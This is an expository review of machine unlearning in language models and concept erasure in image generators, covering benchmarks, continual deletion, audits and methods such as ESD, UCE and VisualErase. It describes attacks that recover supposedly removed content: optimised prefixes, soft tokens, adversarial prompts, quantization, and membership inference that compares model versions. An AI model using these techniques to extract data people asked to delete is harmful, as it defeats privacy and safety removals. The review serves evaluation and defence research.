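In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured damage at many distances from the target. They started from 584 topics in WMDP's biology questions, found related Wikipedia articles, and had a language model write 352,961 questions about them. All eight methods they tested on Llama 3 8B did the most harm near the target. Accuracy recovered smoothly with distance under ELM but stayed low throughout under gradient difference. ELM and RMU each produced nearly the same curve on the other models tested, so the pattern seems to depend more on the method than on the model.

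Their results near the target are milder than those of WMDP++. Questions about the closest topics lost much less accuracy than the WMDP questions. Rinberg and colleagues suspect that the methods suppress particular wordings more than ideas. That could explain the difference, because GPT-5.2 wrote the WMDP++ questions to imitate the style of the hazardous ones, while the Wikipedia questions are written in a different style. The measure of distance is also rough, and unrelated neighbours would make the damage look smaller. For example, the nearest article to Agent Orange, the herbicide, is about an album of the same name.

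Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage to written answers. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) took words from the forget set and wrote harmless open questions around them. For example, a harmful text about mixing two chemicals might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. In the results they highlight, 75.2% of the answers after unlearning got the lowest possible rating, usually because they were gibberish or unfinished, although the original model could answer the same questions.

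Ko and colleagues also trained a second model to search for harmless questions on other subjects that the unlearned model answered badly. Of the questions it found, 98.7% got the lowest rating. This shows that gaps exist far from the unlearning target, but the figure is not an error rate because the search selected for failures. When the researchers added the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning, new gaps appeared elsewhere.

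### Large and repeated requests

A company that honours Nora's request will get others. Lee and colleagues point out that it can't save them up for long, because the GDPR sets a deadline of about a month. MUSE enlarged the news forget set from 0.8 million tokens to 3.3 million and reported the lowest utility at the largest size. Utility also fell over four successive requests.

Handling deletion requests one after another can damage a model more than the sum of the separate deletions. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared requests handled in sequence with the same requests handled independently, at a similar level of forgetting. Handling them in sequence reduced utility more, and the gap widened with each request. One reason is that requests resemble one another. If a thousand people ask for their phone numbers to be removed, nearly every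 forget set will contain the words "phone number", and each round may make the model less likely to produce those words.

Belieni and colleagues made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model forget ten TOFU authors in five requests of two authors each. The table shows TOFU's model utility with and without their remedy. Utility was 0.667 at the start.

| Method | After 1 request | After 3 | After 5 | After 5, with the remedy |
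|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.641 | 0.380 | 0.224 | 0.566 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.634 | 0.026 | 0.056 | 0.477 |
| NPO | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.456 | 0.571 |
| SimNPO | 0.613 | 0.569 | 0.554 | 0.600 |

Training a model to answer "I don't know" looks almost harmless after one removal request, but makes the model useless after three. A test with only one request would have ranked this method above SimNPO.

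The remedy stores the main directions of the activations that each forget set produces, and removes the part of later updates that acts on those directions. In the earlier example, once the layer has forgotten the passage at (3, 1), later updates cannot change its response to that input. They therefore can't restore the passage, or suppress it further and harm its neighbours. But each request uses up directions that later ones might need. With NPO, the remedy also left the model with more of the answers it was meant to forget. Belieni and colleagues ran each test once and did not try to recover the removed content.

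Five requests are very few for a company with millions of users. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested up to 300 requests, using invented personal, copyrighted and harmful texts. They scored retained knowledge against a reference model, where 1 is a perfect match. With gradient ascent, Llama 3 8B's score had reached zero by request 60. The larger Qwen3 14B still scored 0.68 at that point but reached zero by request 180.

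NPO's result also suggests that general tests can understate the loss of knowledge a model was meant to keep. After 300 requests, the Llama model scored only 0.09 for retained knowledge, but its MMLU accuracy was 58%, compared with 66% for the reference model. Xu and colleagues' method, FIT, skips text that repeats earlier requests, uses gentler methods on text that strongly affects the model, and changes only the most relevant quarter of the layers. It kept MMLU accuracy at 66%, but its score for retained knowledge fell from 0.88 after 60 requests to 0.71 after 300.

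Results for methods designed for repeated removal requests vary greatly between studies. ALKN, proposed in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, still scored 0.62 after 300 requests in Xu and colleagues' tests, but it reduced model utility to 0.04 after five requests in Belieni and colleagues' tests. The studies used different scales, but a developer could not use either to predict how ALKN would perform on a new model.

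### Forgetting narrowly and retaining broadly

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, July 2026) argues that forgetting and retaining have to generalise in different ways. The model must forget a few facts, however someone asks about them, and keep everything else. Nobody can list everything else, so a short retain set has to protect far more than it contains. In Nora's case, the model should fail to give her phone number however the question is worded, and fail to say whose number 555-0142 is. It should still know her birthplace, her trade and how to write a phone number.

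To test both forgetting and retention, they chose four real topics, including the Challenger disaster of 1986, and listed 25 facts about each. They asked for each fact directly, in reverse (giving the fact and asking for the topic) and indirectly, without naming the topic. A fact counted as forgotten only if no wording of the question revealed it. The retention questions varied in how closely they related to the topic. Some were about the same shuttle, such as the year of its first flight. Others shared only a word with the topic, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep, or only a sentence form, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres.

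Researchers tested six methods for making a small Llama model unlearn a space shuttle disaster. They first trained it in the usual way, with direct questions about the disaster and a retain set of related topics. After unlearning with negative preference optimization (NPO), the model revealed only 16% of the facts when asked directly, but 96% across all wordings of the questions. The original model had answered 44% of the questions about the shuttle's other history. After unlearning with four of the six methods, it answered none of them, although its general knowledge hardly changed under most methods.

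RMU, which resisted recovery best in WMDP++, revealed every fact here under some wording. Peleg and colleagues found that it was triggered by the capitalized word "Challenger" in any context, but not by lowercase "challenger". It therefore damaged answers to harmless questions that contained the name and failed to block answers to reverse questions, which leave the name out.

Better training data helped most methods. When Peleg and colleagues added reverse questions to the forget set, and look-alike questions and questions about the rest of the shuttle's history to the retain set, the share of facts the model revealed after NPO fell from 96% to 12%. With gradient difference, that share fell from 16% to 4%, and the average score on retained questions rose from 24% to 45%, compared with 51% for the original model. After RMU, the model still revealed every fact. Much of the damage in earlier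 studies may therefore come from retain sets that lacked questions close to the forgotten material.

Knowledge closest to the forgotten topics was still the hardest to protect. The next table shows results after the model had been trained on the better data to forget all four topics in turn. JensUn++, the researchers' own method, trains the model to refuse questions about the topic and to match its original predictions on the retain set.

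| Method | Facts still revealed | Closest retained knowledge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 44% | 58% |
| Gradient difference | 38% | 17% | 57% |
| NPO | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| JensUn++ | 3% | 39% | 58% |

JensUn++ comes closest to making a model forget only the targeted facts, and the facts it targeted first stayed hidden while it targeted the others. But it trains the model to refuse, so the facts may still be in the parameters. Its training and test questions follow the same plan, which may give it an advantage over methods designed for other kinds of data. Someone also has to write that plan for each topic and decide in advance which neighbouring facts the model should keep.

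## Can a test or an audit show that content is gone?

Suppose Nora hires an auditor to check the company's claim that its model no longer holds her phone number. Even if a hundred questions don't produce the number, the next one might. If the auditor gets the number, the test itself may have supplied it. Researchers have found both problems in published tests of unlearning.

### What a good score can miss

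*LLM Unlearning Benchmarks Are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024. In 82% of those papers, the researchers asked one set of questions about the forgotten content and a separate set about everything else. Thaker and colleagues then made small changes to such questions, without trying to trick the model.

One change joined two TOFU questions in a single prompt, asking for the names of a forgotten author, Nikolai Abilov, and a retained one, Adwoa Ampomah. A model retrained without Abilov got the first wrong and the second right, as it should. A model trained to say "I don't know" refused to answer either question. With ECO, which uses a classifier to spot questions about forgotten content and then corrupts them, the model gave both names correctly. Both methods had done well on separate questions because they only had to classify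 each one as being about forgotten or retained content. Gradient ascent, usually considered a weaker method, handled pairs about as well as single questions, though its answers were worse overall.

Thaker and colleagues also changed the harmless MMLU questions that researchers use alongside WMDP. They replaced one wrong answer in each question with "SARS-CoV-2", the virus that causes Covid-19. The term appears often in WMDP's forget set. The original Zephyr 7B generally did a little better on the changed questions. After RMU, its accuracy on them fell by 28 percentage points, to nearly the level of guessing. This fits Peleg and colleagues' finding that RMU can react to a single word in any context.

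A method can also score well on a benchmark but fail outside it. Almost every TOFU question or answer contains the author's full name, so Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that replaces the output with an apology when it finds a forgotten name. It was right every time on the two smaller forget sets and 99.7% of the time on the largest, where one item gave only a surname. The filter leaves the model unchanged and would not catch a question that described the author without naming them.

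The first version of ECO relied on an even less useful clue, the line naming the subject that the testing software puts above each question. The names of harmless subjects tended to include the word "college". ECO's classifier had learned from WMDP's test questions instead of the documents supplied for unlearning, and without the subject line it was right only 37% of the time, which is worse than chance.

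Thaker and colleagues blame vague targets for some of this. If a benchmark names a subject or a person without listing the texts to forget, its questions become the only definition of success, and developers have good reason to fit their methods to those questions. The correct result can also be unclear. RMU lowered Zephyr's accuracy on college virology from 52.4% to 25.9%. That counts as damage under WMDP, but some loss may be unavoidable when a model forgets how to make dangerous viruses.

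Even when the content to be forgotten is clearly defined, a test may cover too little of it. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, used software to split MUSE's forget sets into single facts, such as "Harry Potter attends Hogwarts School". MUSE's questions covered only 0.78% of the 24,763 facts in the news articles and 7.11% of the 41,123 facts in the Harry Potter books. Jiang and colleagues then had a language model write 69,609 new questions about the news articles.

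On MUSE's 100 news questions, NPO with a KL penalty reduced the number of answers containing every word of the correct one from 33 to 19, or by 42%. On the new questions, the number fell from 4,688 to 3,780, or by 19%. The method therefore seems to have removed less than the MUSE result indicated, although 100 questions give only a rough estimate. Jiang and colleagues also describe the rise from 33 to 4,688 such answers in the original model as a 142-fold gain in detection, which is misleading because they used roughly 700 times as many questions.

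Test results also depend on the form of the answer. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, tried to recover WMDP's biology answers by putting an optimised piece of text before each question. Accuracy was 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but 26.3% when the model had to write its own answer. Guessing rarely produces a correct written answer, so 26.3% could still reflect real knowledge. In another test, NPO made correct written answers easier to obtain than from the original model, even though it reduced success when the model chose a letter.

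### When a bad score is a false alarm

A model can fail an unlearning test because it knows something it was supposed to keep. Jiang and colleagues found that about a third of the facts in each of MUSE's forget sets also appeared in the corresponding retain set. Of the 2,922 facts from the Harry Potter books that MUSE's questions covered, 84% were in both. When they excluded the shared facts from their own news questions, the NPO model's accuracy fell from 10.5% to 5.4%. These figures are estimates because a manual check found that the software had extracted only 76% of the news facts and 61% of the book facts accurately.

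Removing the overlap still leaves some false alarms. In the paper's example of a failure, an unlearned model still answers that the Orkney Islands became part of Scotland in 1472, a fact it could have learned from an encyclopedia. Asking MUSE's reference model the same questions would have shown how many such answers to expect, but Jiang and colleagues report no results for that model.

Some tests teach the model the content they are supposed to detect. Many recovery tests train an unlearned model on retained material, on the assumption that this reveals nothing about the forgotten material. Feng and colleagues checked this with Phi-1.5, which came out before TOFU and so could not have been trained on its invented authors. After training on multiple-choice questions about some of the authors, the model did significantly better on questions about the others. The authors' biographies probably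 share patterns, since GPT-4 wrote them all. Deeb and Roger ran a similar check with random birth years and got results close to guessing, so the problem depends on the data.

The optimised text that Feng and colleagues put before the questions may carry information as well. It was 100 tokens long, from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so it could hold up to

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

Picking out one of four options takes two bits. Giving the right option for 55% of WMDP's roughly 1,300 biology questions would take

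1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits

The text could therefore, in principle, contain all the answers it seems to recover. To test this, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a small Llama model on the biology questions until it had memorised them. They then used seven of the questions to optimise a text on that copy, and gave the text to the untouched original. The original's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

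A text optimised on seven questions is unlikely to have encoded hundreds of answers. It may instead have helped the model use knowledge it already had. However, this model had not undergone unlearning, so a similar rise in an unlearned model would not by itself prove that the unlearning had failed. Feng and colleagues recommend that testers state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the test can supply.

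### An input that can draw out anything

The clearest false alarms come from soft tokens, which are vectors that don't correspond to words, like those in SPUL's learned prefix. A tester chooses a piece of text and adjusts the vectors until the model produces it. Researchers had previously used this technique to extract supposedly forgotten text. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried it on models that had never seen the text. The table shows the average number of soft tokens they needed to make Llama 2 7B give TOFU's answers.

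| Version of the model | Soft tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Never trained on the authors | 3.07 |
| Trained on the authors | 2.95 |
| Unlearned with gradient ascent | 3.34 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 3.11 |
| Unlearned with "I don't know" training | 3.40 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The number of soft tokens needed is a coarse measure, because the researchers doubled it after each failure, and it varied widely between questions. A finer measure might reveal a small difference. But recovering an answer this way cannot show that a model kept it, since the same technique gets the answer from a model that never had it.

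Chen and colleagues also got models to output strings of random characters, which were very unlikely to have been in any training data. One soft token was enough to produce 150 characters, and ten produced more than 400. Each character came from a set of 94, so 150 of them carry about 980 bits. A single soft token for Llama 2 7B has about 4,000 adjustable numbers, more than enough to encode the string. The technique amounts to training the model to produce one chosen text. Nora's auditor could use it to get 555-0142 from the company's model, but could get 555-0143 the same way.

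This does not mean that the unlearning methods worked. Chen and colleagues note that simple rewording defeats many of them. Their point is that a fair test needs a control: the tester must make the same attempt, with the same effort, on a model that never saw the content. The evidence that content remains is then

success rate on the unlearned model − success rate on the never-trained model

The same control would also account for lucky guesses, facts learned from other sources and anything the model learns from the test itself. Gupta and colleagues' study of reworded questions lacked this control. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* proposes auditing a model by disturbing its internal activations instead of changing the prompt, which would also need the control.

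Nobody has a copy of the company's model trained without Nora's page, so her auditor could instead compare her phone number with hundreds of random numbers in the same format. If 555-0142 is much easier to extract than the others, the model probably still holds it. If it is equally hard to extract, the audit has found no trace of it, though another test might.

### How removal can reveal what was removed

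Even perfect removal can reveal that the content was once in the training data. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the shops in Duluth in May and again in June, and only the answers about Nora have changed. They could guess that the chatbot had been trained on her page and that she had asked for its removal.

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models*, measured this effect, mainly on image classifiers. They retrained each classifier from scratch without the chosen pictures, so the removal was exact. They used membership inference to judge whether a picture had been in the original training data and later removed. Standard tests that used only the original model were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The best test that compared the two models was right 81% of the time for chest X-rays,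 68% for photographs of celebrities and 94% for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. It needed only the classifiers' predicted labels, not their probabilities.

Having both models also made it easier to reconstruct removed pictures. Reconstructions of the X-rays scored 0.50 with the original model's parameters alone and up to 0.95 with both models' parameters, where 1 is a perfect match.

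After Qian and colleagues removed a random tenth of the training data and retrained the model, many of the remaining pictures became easier to identify as training data. One likely reason is that a model depends more on an unusual example once similar ones are gone. The defences the team tested had limited effect.

Membership inference by comparing versions also worked on the 1.3-billion-parameter language model GPT-Neo. The risk is greater for open-weight models, because anyone may have kept the old version. With a hosted chatbot, an attacker would need to have saved earlier answers. This kind of leak can happen even when removal succeeds, because people could already use the model before it was changed.

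### Evidence that a company could give

Nora might reasonably want some evidence of the deletion. In a November 2026 paper, Tiwary and colleagues argue that an unlearned model should meet four requirements:

- It does not give the forgotten facts.
- It still gives the others.
- Outsiders cannot tell from its answers which questions concern forgotten material.
- The company can show that it changed the model's treatment of the requested data in particular, which they call auditability.

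To measure auditability, the company compares the original model, P₀, with the unlearned one, Pᵤ. For each known answer, it computes the log-probability gap:

G = average over the answer's tokens of [log P₀(token) − log Pᵤ(token)]

If the original model gave each token of Nora's number a probability of 90% and the new one gives it 0.9%, the gap in log probability is log 100, or about 4.6. If the probability of each token of her birthplace fell from 90% to 88%, the gap is about 0.02. The auditability score is an AUC, the chance that a random answer from the forget set has a larger gap than a random answer from the retain set. Tiwary and colleagues also tried three other ways of comparing the models and used whichever gave each method its best score.

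To test for leakage, they looked for answers that seemed abnormal, such as refusals and repetitive text. They compared answers about forgotten authors with answers about authors who appeared nowhere in the data. The next table gives the results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had unlearned a tenth of TOFU's authors. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Method | Forgetting | Retention | Resistance to leakage | Auditability | Requirements it fails |
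|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" training | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 1.00 | Leakage |
| NPO | 0.93 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Retention |
| PDU | 0.89 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Retention |
| UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 1.00 | Retention |
| SimNPO | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.99 | Retention |
| WGA | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 1.00 | Retention, leakage |
| RMU | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 1.00 | Retention, leakage |
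| Gradient difference | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 1.00 | Retention, leakage |
| Gradient ascent | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.54 | Forgetting, retention, auditability |
| SatImp | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.76 | Forgetting, retention, auditability |
| CEU | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.70 | Forgetting, retention, auditability |

None of the eleven methods meets all four requirements, though this might not hold for every model. WGA is a form of gradient ascent that gives less weight to tokens that are already improbable. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama had to forget only two authors, WGA scored 0.80, 0.91, 1.00 and 1.00 on the four requirements.

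The proposed fix has two stages. The first, GapWiden, further trains any unlearned model whose auditability is below 0.95. It penalises forgotten answers with a gap below 6, which means that their tokens must become about 400 times less probable on average, and keeps the gap for retained answers near zero. This makes the forgotten subjects easier for outsiders to spot, so the second stage, GapVeil, controls what users see:

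1. The original model drafts an answer.
2. The company computes the draft's gap. If the gap is small, the user gets the draft.
3. If the gap is large, the original model writes another draft without the content words of the rejected one.
4. After three more drafts, if none has passed, the user gets the draft that came closest.

In tests where the 8-billion-parameter model had to forget a tenth of the authors, average retention across the eleven methods rose from 0.63 to 0.96, and resistance to leakage rose from 0.75 to 0.99. But on MUSE's news articles, retention fell from 0.57 to 0.38. Tiwary and colleagues attribute this drop to overlap between the articles to forget and those to keep, which made the system reject correct answers.

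Retention is high because the original model generates every answer, and the unlearned model is used only to help decide which answers to block. The original model still holds the data, so this is suppression, and the company would have to keep that model running for as long as it offered the service. Tiwary and colleagues warn against using the method with open-weight models, because someone with the parameters might exploit the gap to extract the data that a user had asked to delete.

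Rejecting words does not always stop a model from revealing the fact. One TOFU question asks whether the works of Kalkidan Abera, an invented author, have academic uses. The original model answered that several health science courses use her books. With the fix, the model answered that her works "are widely used as textbook materials". The forgetting score is based on matching words from the correct answer, so it would miss this.

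The gap is also limited as evidence. It shows that the company made an answer less probable, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that lowering a model's numerical precision can bring suppressed text back. GapWiden also trains the model directly on the quantity that the audit measures, so a large gap afterwards is little evidence of anything else. Only the company has both models, so Nora would have to trust its figures or persuade it to let an independent auditor compute them.

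### Small models and large ones

Most of these experiments used language models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, and the largest in Qian and colleagues' benchmark had 13 billion. The models behind the leading chatbots are probably much larger, and it is uncertain how well the results apply to them.

Even within the small range of model sizes that Tiwary and colleagues tested, larger models did better on retention. Average retention before their fix rose from 0.31 at 1 billion parameters to 0.63 at 8 billion. But "I don't know" training was easier for outsiders to detect in larger models. A simple check for first-person openings and negative words separated forgotten authors from new ones with an AUC of 0.61 at 1 billion parameters, 0.73 at 3 billion and 0.88 at 8 billion.

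A larger model might have room to store facts more separately, so that removing one does less harm to the rest. It might also memorise far more text, as Llama 3.1 70B did with *Harry Potter*, and be better at working out a missing fact from related ones. Chen and colleagues expect their finding about soft tokens to hold for larger models, since larger models can represent more. That seems reasonable, but extrapolating from an 8-billion-parameter model can't settle the other questions.

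The right control is also hardest to get at that scale, because it requires training a second large model without the forget set. A developer could avoid that expense by planting invented phone numbers with random digits in the pretraining data of its next model and later trying to unlearn them. Testers could then compare the planted numbers with random ones the developer never used. This would show whether the method can remove a detail like Nora's from that model.

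## How is unwanted content removed from models that make or read images?

People usually ask the developer of an image generator to remove a concept rather than a particular file. A painter may want the generator to stop imitating her style, or a singer may want it to stop drawing his face. Most of this work is therefore concept erasure, which means changing a generator so that it no longer produces a chosen subject, style, person or kind of content. Leaving pictures out of the training data may not achieve this. CommonCanvas, for example, still drew Mickey Mouse. Models that read images and answer in text may reveal a forgotten fact when a user shows them a picture instead of typing a name.

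### From noise to picture

Most image generators are diffusion models. In training, a program takes a captioned picture x₀, mixes in random noise ε, and has the model predict the noise:

x_t = α_t x₀ + σ_t ε

The number t sets the amount of noise. As t rises, α_t falls and σ_t grows, until none of the picture is left. Training reduces the squared difference between the real noise and the model's prediction, ε_θ(x_t, c), where c is the caption.

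To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. The model predicts the noise, the program removes part of it, and the cycle repeats, often about 50 times. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture and expands it at the end. Many newer generators also work in steps but use flow matching, in which the model predicts the direction from noise to picture rather than the noise itself.

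A text encoder turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers. In cross-attention layers, one grid of parameters turns that list into a key and another turns it into a value. Each region of the unfinished picture has a query, and the match between query and key determines how much of each token's value the region takes in. With the prompt "a violin on a red chair", the region where the chair is forming should draw mostly on "red" and "chair". *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) describes cross-attention as the mechanism that gives words their visual meaning.

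Generators usually exaggerate the effect of the prompt. At each step the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, ∅, and the program combines them:

guided prediction = ε(∅) + s × [ε(c) − ε(∅)]

This is classifier-free guidance. A typical value of s is 7.5.

### Steering away from a concept

The ESD method, short for Erasing Stable Diffusion, runs guidance in reverse. Gandikota and other colleagues introduced it in 2023, and *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) describes its loss as the main erasure term in many later methods. With ε₀ for a frozen copy of the original model, *FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives the loss as

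L_ESD = average of ‖ε_θ(x_t, c) − target‖²

target = ε₀(x_t, ∅) − η × [ε₀(x_t, c) − ε₀(x_t, ∅)]

The term in brackets is the change that the words "Van Gogh" make to the original model's prediction. ESD subtracts that change, multiplied by η, from the prediction for an empty prompt and trains the model to give the result whenever the prompt contains "Van Gogh". A larger η moves the result further from the original model's prediction for "Van Gogh".

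Suppose the prediction for one spot in the picture is 0.5 with an empty prompt and 0.7 with "Van Gogh". The difference is 0.2, so with η = 1 the target is 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.3. With s = 7.5, the original model's guided prediction is 0.5 + 7.5 × 0.2, or 2.0. If the prediction for the empty prompt stays at 0.5, the edited model's guided prediction is 0.5 − 7.5 × 0.2, or −1.0. Guidance therefore shifts the prediction by 1.5 in both models, but in the edited model the shift is away from the style.

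ESD needs no training pictures, because the frozen copy supplies the targets. One version changes only the cross-attention layers and is suited to removing artistic styles, which users normally ask for by name. A second changes the remaining layers and is suited to removing nudity, which can appear without any particular word in the prompt.

ESD suppresses Van Gogh's style by steering the generator away from it. A generator trained without any of his paintings would presumably treat his name like any other unfamiliar name and would not steer away from his style. *CRCE* (2025) points out that ESD also takes no account of neighbouring concepts.

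The same target works for video generators, as in *FADE* (2026). It may work less well in generators that need only a few steps. Developers train these models to include the effect of guidance in a single prediction, and *Haste Makes Waste?* proposes that this distorts the direction ESD relies on.

### Rewriting the links between words and pictures

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, involves no training. It changes only the grids that produce keys and values in cross-attention, and it finds the new grids with a formula. Let W₀ be an original grid, E the concepts to erase and P the concepts to keep. UCE looks for the grid W that minimises

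sum over E of ‖W c_i − W₀ c*‖² + sum over P of ‖W c_j − W₀ c_j‖²

Here c_i and c_j are the encoded names of the concepts, and c* is a replacement. To erase an artist's style, the replacement might be the word "art". For nudity it is an empty prompt. The first sum makes the artist's name produce what "art" used to produce, and the second keeps other names as they were. Because both sums contain only squares, the best W has an exact solution:

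W = (Σ_E W₀ c* c_iᵀ + Σ_P W₀ c_j c_jᵀ) × (Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

The edit takes less than a minute. When a name to erase resembles a name to keep, the edit is a compromise between erasing one and preserving the other. If their encodings were identical, the best W would send both names to a point halfway between "art" and the original style.

Gandikota and colleagues tested how many of 1,000 listed artists they could erase from Stable Diffusion while keeping the rest. The table gives two measures of general quality. FID compares generated pictures with real photographs, and lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and higher is better.

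| Artists erased | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.49 | 31.32 |
| 10 | 15.56 | 31.48 |
| 100 | 15.09 | 30.08 |
| 500 | 72.40 | 21.06 |
| 1,000 | 85.48 | 16.79 |

The generator showed little general damage after 100 erasures but was close to useless after 500. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lists later methods that go further. MACE, which combines such edits with small trained adapters, can erase up to 100 concepts, and EMCID can erase more than 1,000.

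Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) say in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* that developers using formulas of this kind must choose between weak edits that leave traces of the concept and strong ones that spoil the pictures. They add that the damage accumulates with each successive edit.

### Training against hostile prompts

ESD and UCE both start from the concept's name. A user may be able to get the concept back with other words, or with a prompt that a program has optimised for the purpose. AdvUnlearn, introduced in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024), includes such prompts in the training. It alternates between two tasks:

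1. Find a prompt that makes the current model produce the concept again.
2. Train the model not to produce the concept for that prompt.

This training alone lowered image quality considerably, so AdvUnlearn also penalises changes to the model's behaviour on a set of harmless prompts, much as the retain term does in language model unlearning.

AdvUnlearn changes the text encoder, not the part of the model that draws the picture. Changing the encoder resisted hostile prompts better than changing the drawing part, and a developer can reuse the edited encoder in other generators. But the drawing part still has whatever ability it had before, and anyone running an open-weight generator could put the original encoder back.

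RMU, the method that scrambles a language model's activations, can also be applied to the text encoder. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, first pushed the encoder's early activations in random directions. Unsafe results on 931 test prompts fell from 24.81% to 0.75%, but the CLIP score also fell, from 0.310 to 0.187 on their scale, because early layers hold features that many concepts share. Their own method, HiRM, still changes only the first block of layers but measures success at the last one, where the encoder has combined those features into whole concepts. An encoder edited this way also worked in Flux, a newer generator, without further training.

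STEREO searches more thoroughly than AdvUnlearn. It repeatedly looks for inputs that bring the concept back, erasing the concept again after each search, then runs a final round of training against all the inputs it found. *SuMa* (2025) reports that STEREO passes a recovery test that several other methods fail, but somewhat reduces image quality.

### How researchers test concept erasure

The usual test for unsafe content is I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts collected from real users. It covers hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Researchers generate a picture for each prompt and use a detector to count the unsafe ones.

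UnlearnCanvas tests whether image generators can forget particular painting styles and objects. It covers 60 styles and 20 kinds of object, which make 1,200 combinations. If a generator has to forget one style, testers check that the style is gone and that the generator can still produce the other 59 styles and all 20 objects. This can reveal damage to boundary knowledge, which is knowledge closely related to what was removed.

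For general quality, most papers generate pictures from ordinary captions in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and report FID and the CLIP score. To compute FID, an image-recognition network turns every picture into a list of numbers. If the generated pictures have the average μ₁ and the spread Σ₁ (a covariance matrix), and the real photographs have μ₂ and Σ₂, then

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace[Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½]

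The CLIP model encodes pictures and text as vectors in the same space. The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between a picture's vector and a text's vector, usually multiplied by 100.

FID and CLIP score measure different things, so one can improve while the other worsens. In one comparison, MACE improved Stable Diffusion's FID from 14.0 to 12.4 but lowered its CLIP score from 26.6 to 23.5. The pictures resembled photographs more closely but matched their captions less well. FID also depends heavily on the set-up. Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 14.0 in one 2026 paper and 27.18 in another, so readers can compare methods by FID only within the same paper.

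Detectors also make errors. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined NudeNet, the most common nudity detector. In one recovery test on the paper's edited generator, NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases, but the researchers checked those 36 and found no nudity. The detector had flagged blurred patches, men's bare chests, suits of armour and puppets.

Their check combines NudeNet with a model that answers questions about the picture, and it errs in the other direction. On 83 hand-labelled images, it raised no false alarms but missed 4 of the 19 that showed nudity. They also used these images to set its thresholds, so it may do worse on others. Object classifiers also make mistakes. When Xiang and colleagues erased the tench, a freshwater fish, the standard classifier still detected tench in fishing scenes and in pictures of other fish, so they published no score for tench.

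### VisualErase and the text-free probe

The methods described so far mainly change how the generator responds to words. Xiang and colleagues argue that these methods can leave its visual ability intact, and in their October 2026 paper they try to change that ability directly.

VisualErase learns from pairs of pictures. One picture has the unwanted concept, and an editing program makes a counterpart without it, with everything else as similar as possible. For Van Gogh's style, the counterparts are realistic versions of the same scenes. If z is the compressed original and z′ the compressed counterpart, the program adds noise to the original as usual:

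z_t = α_t z + σ_t ε

Any noise prediction ε̂ implies a guess at the clean picture, (z_t − σ_t ε̂) / α_t. Setting that guess equal to z′ gives the prediction that would lead to the counterpart:

ε_target = (z_t − α_t z′) / σ_t

Suppose one entry of z is 1 and the matching entry of z′ is 0.5. With α_t = 0.8, σ_t = 0.6 and noise of 0.5, z_t is 1.1. The ordinary training target would be the true noise, 0.5. The new target is (1.1 − 0.4) / 0.6, or about 1.17. Subtracting that much noise, scaled by σ_t, and dividing by α_t gives 0.5, the entry of z′.

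The generator trains towards this target twice, once with the picture's caption and once with an empty prompt. A third loss term keeps its predictions on the counterparts close to the original model's.

Xiang and colleagues compared VisualErase with eight other methods for erasing Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used a classifier to check whether each picture was in his style. Six of their seven tests for recovering the erased style used altered prompts or learned substitutes for words. The seventh, TINA+, used no text and worked back from an existing picture to starting noise from which the generator might produce the style again. The table shows five of the nine methods.

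| Method | Style appears with ordinary prompts | Highest rate in the six text-based tests | Text-free probe | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 96% | 76% | 14.0 | 26.6 |
| ESD | 2% | 32% | 60% | 14.5 | 25.9 |
| MACE | 4% | 56% | 72% | 12.4 | 23.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 44% | 68% | 14.1 | 26.2 |
| STEREO | 0% | 4% | 46% | 15.8 | 26.0 |
| VisualErase | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14.7 | 26.5 |

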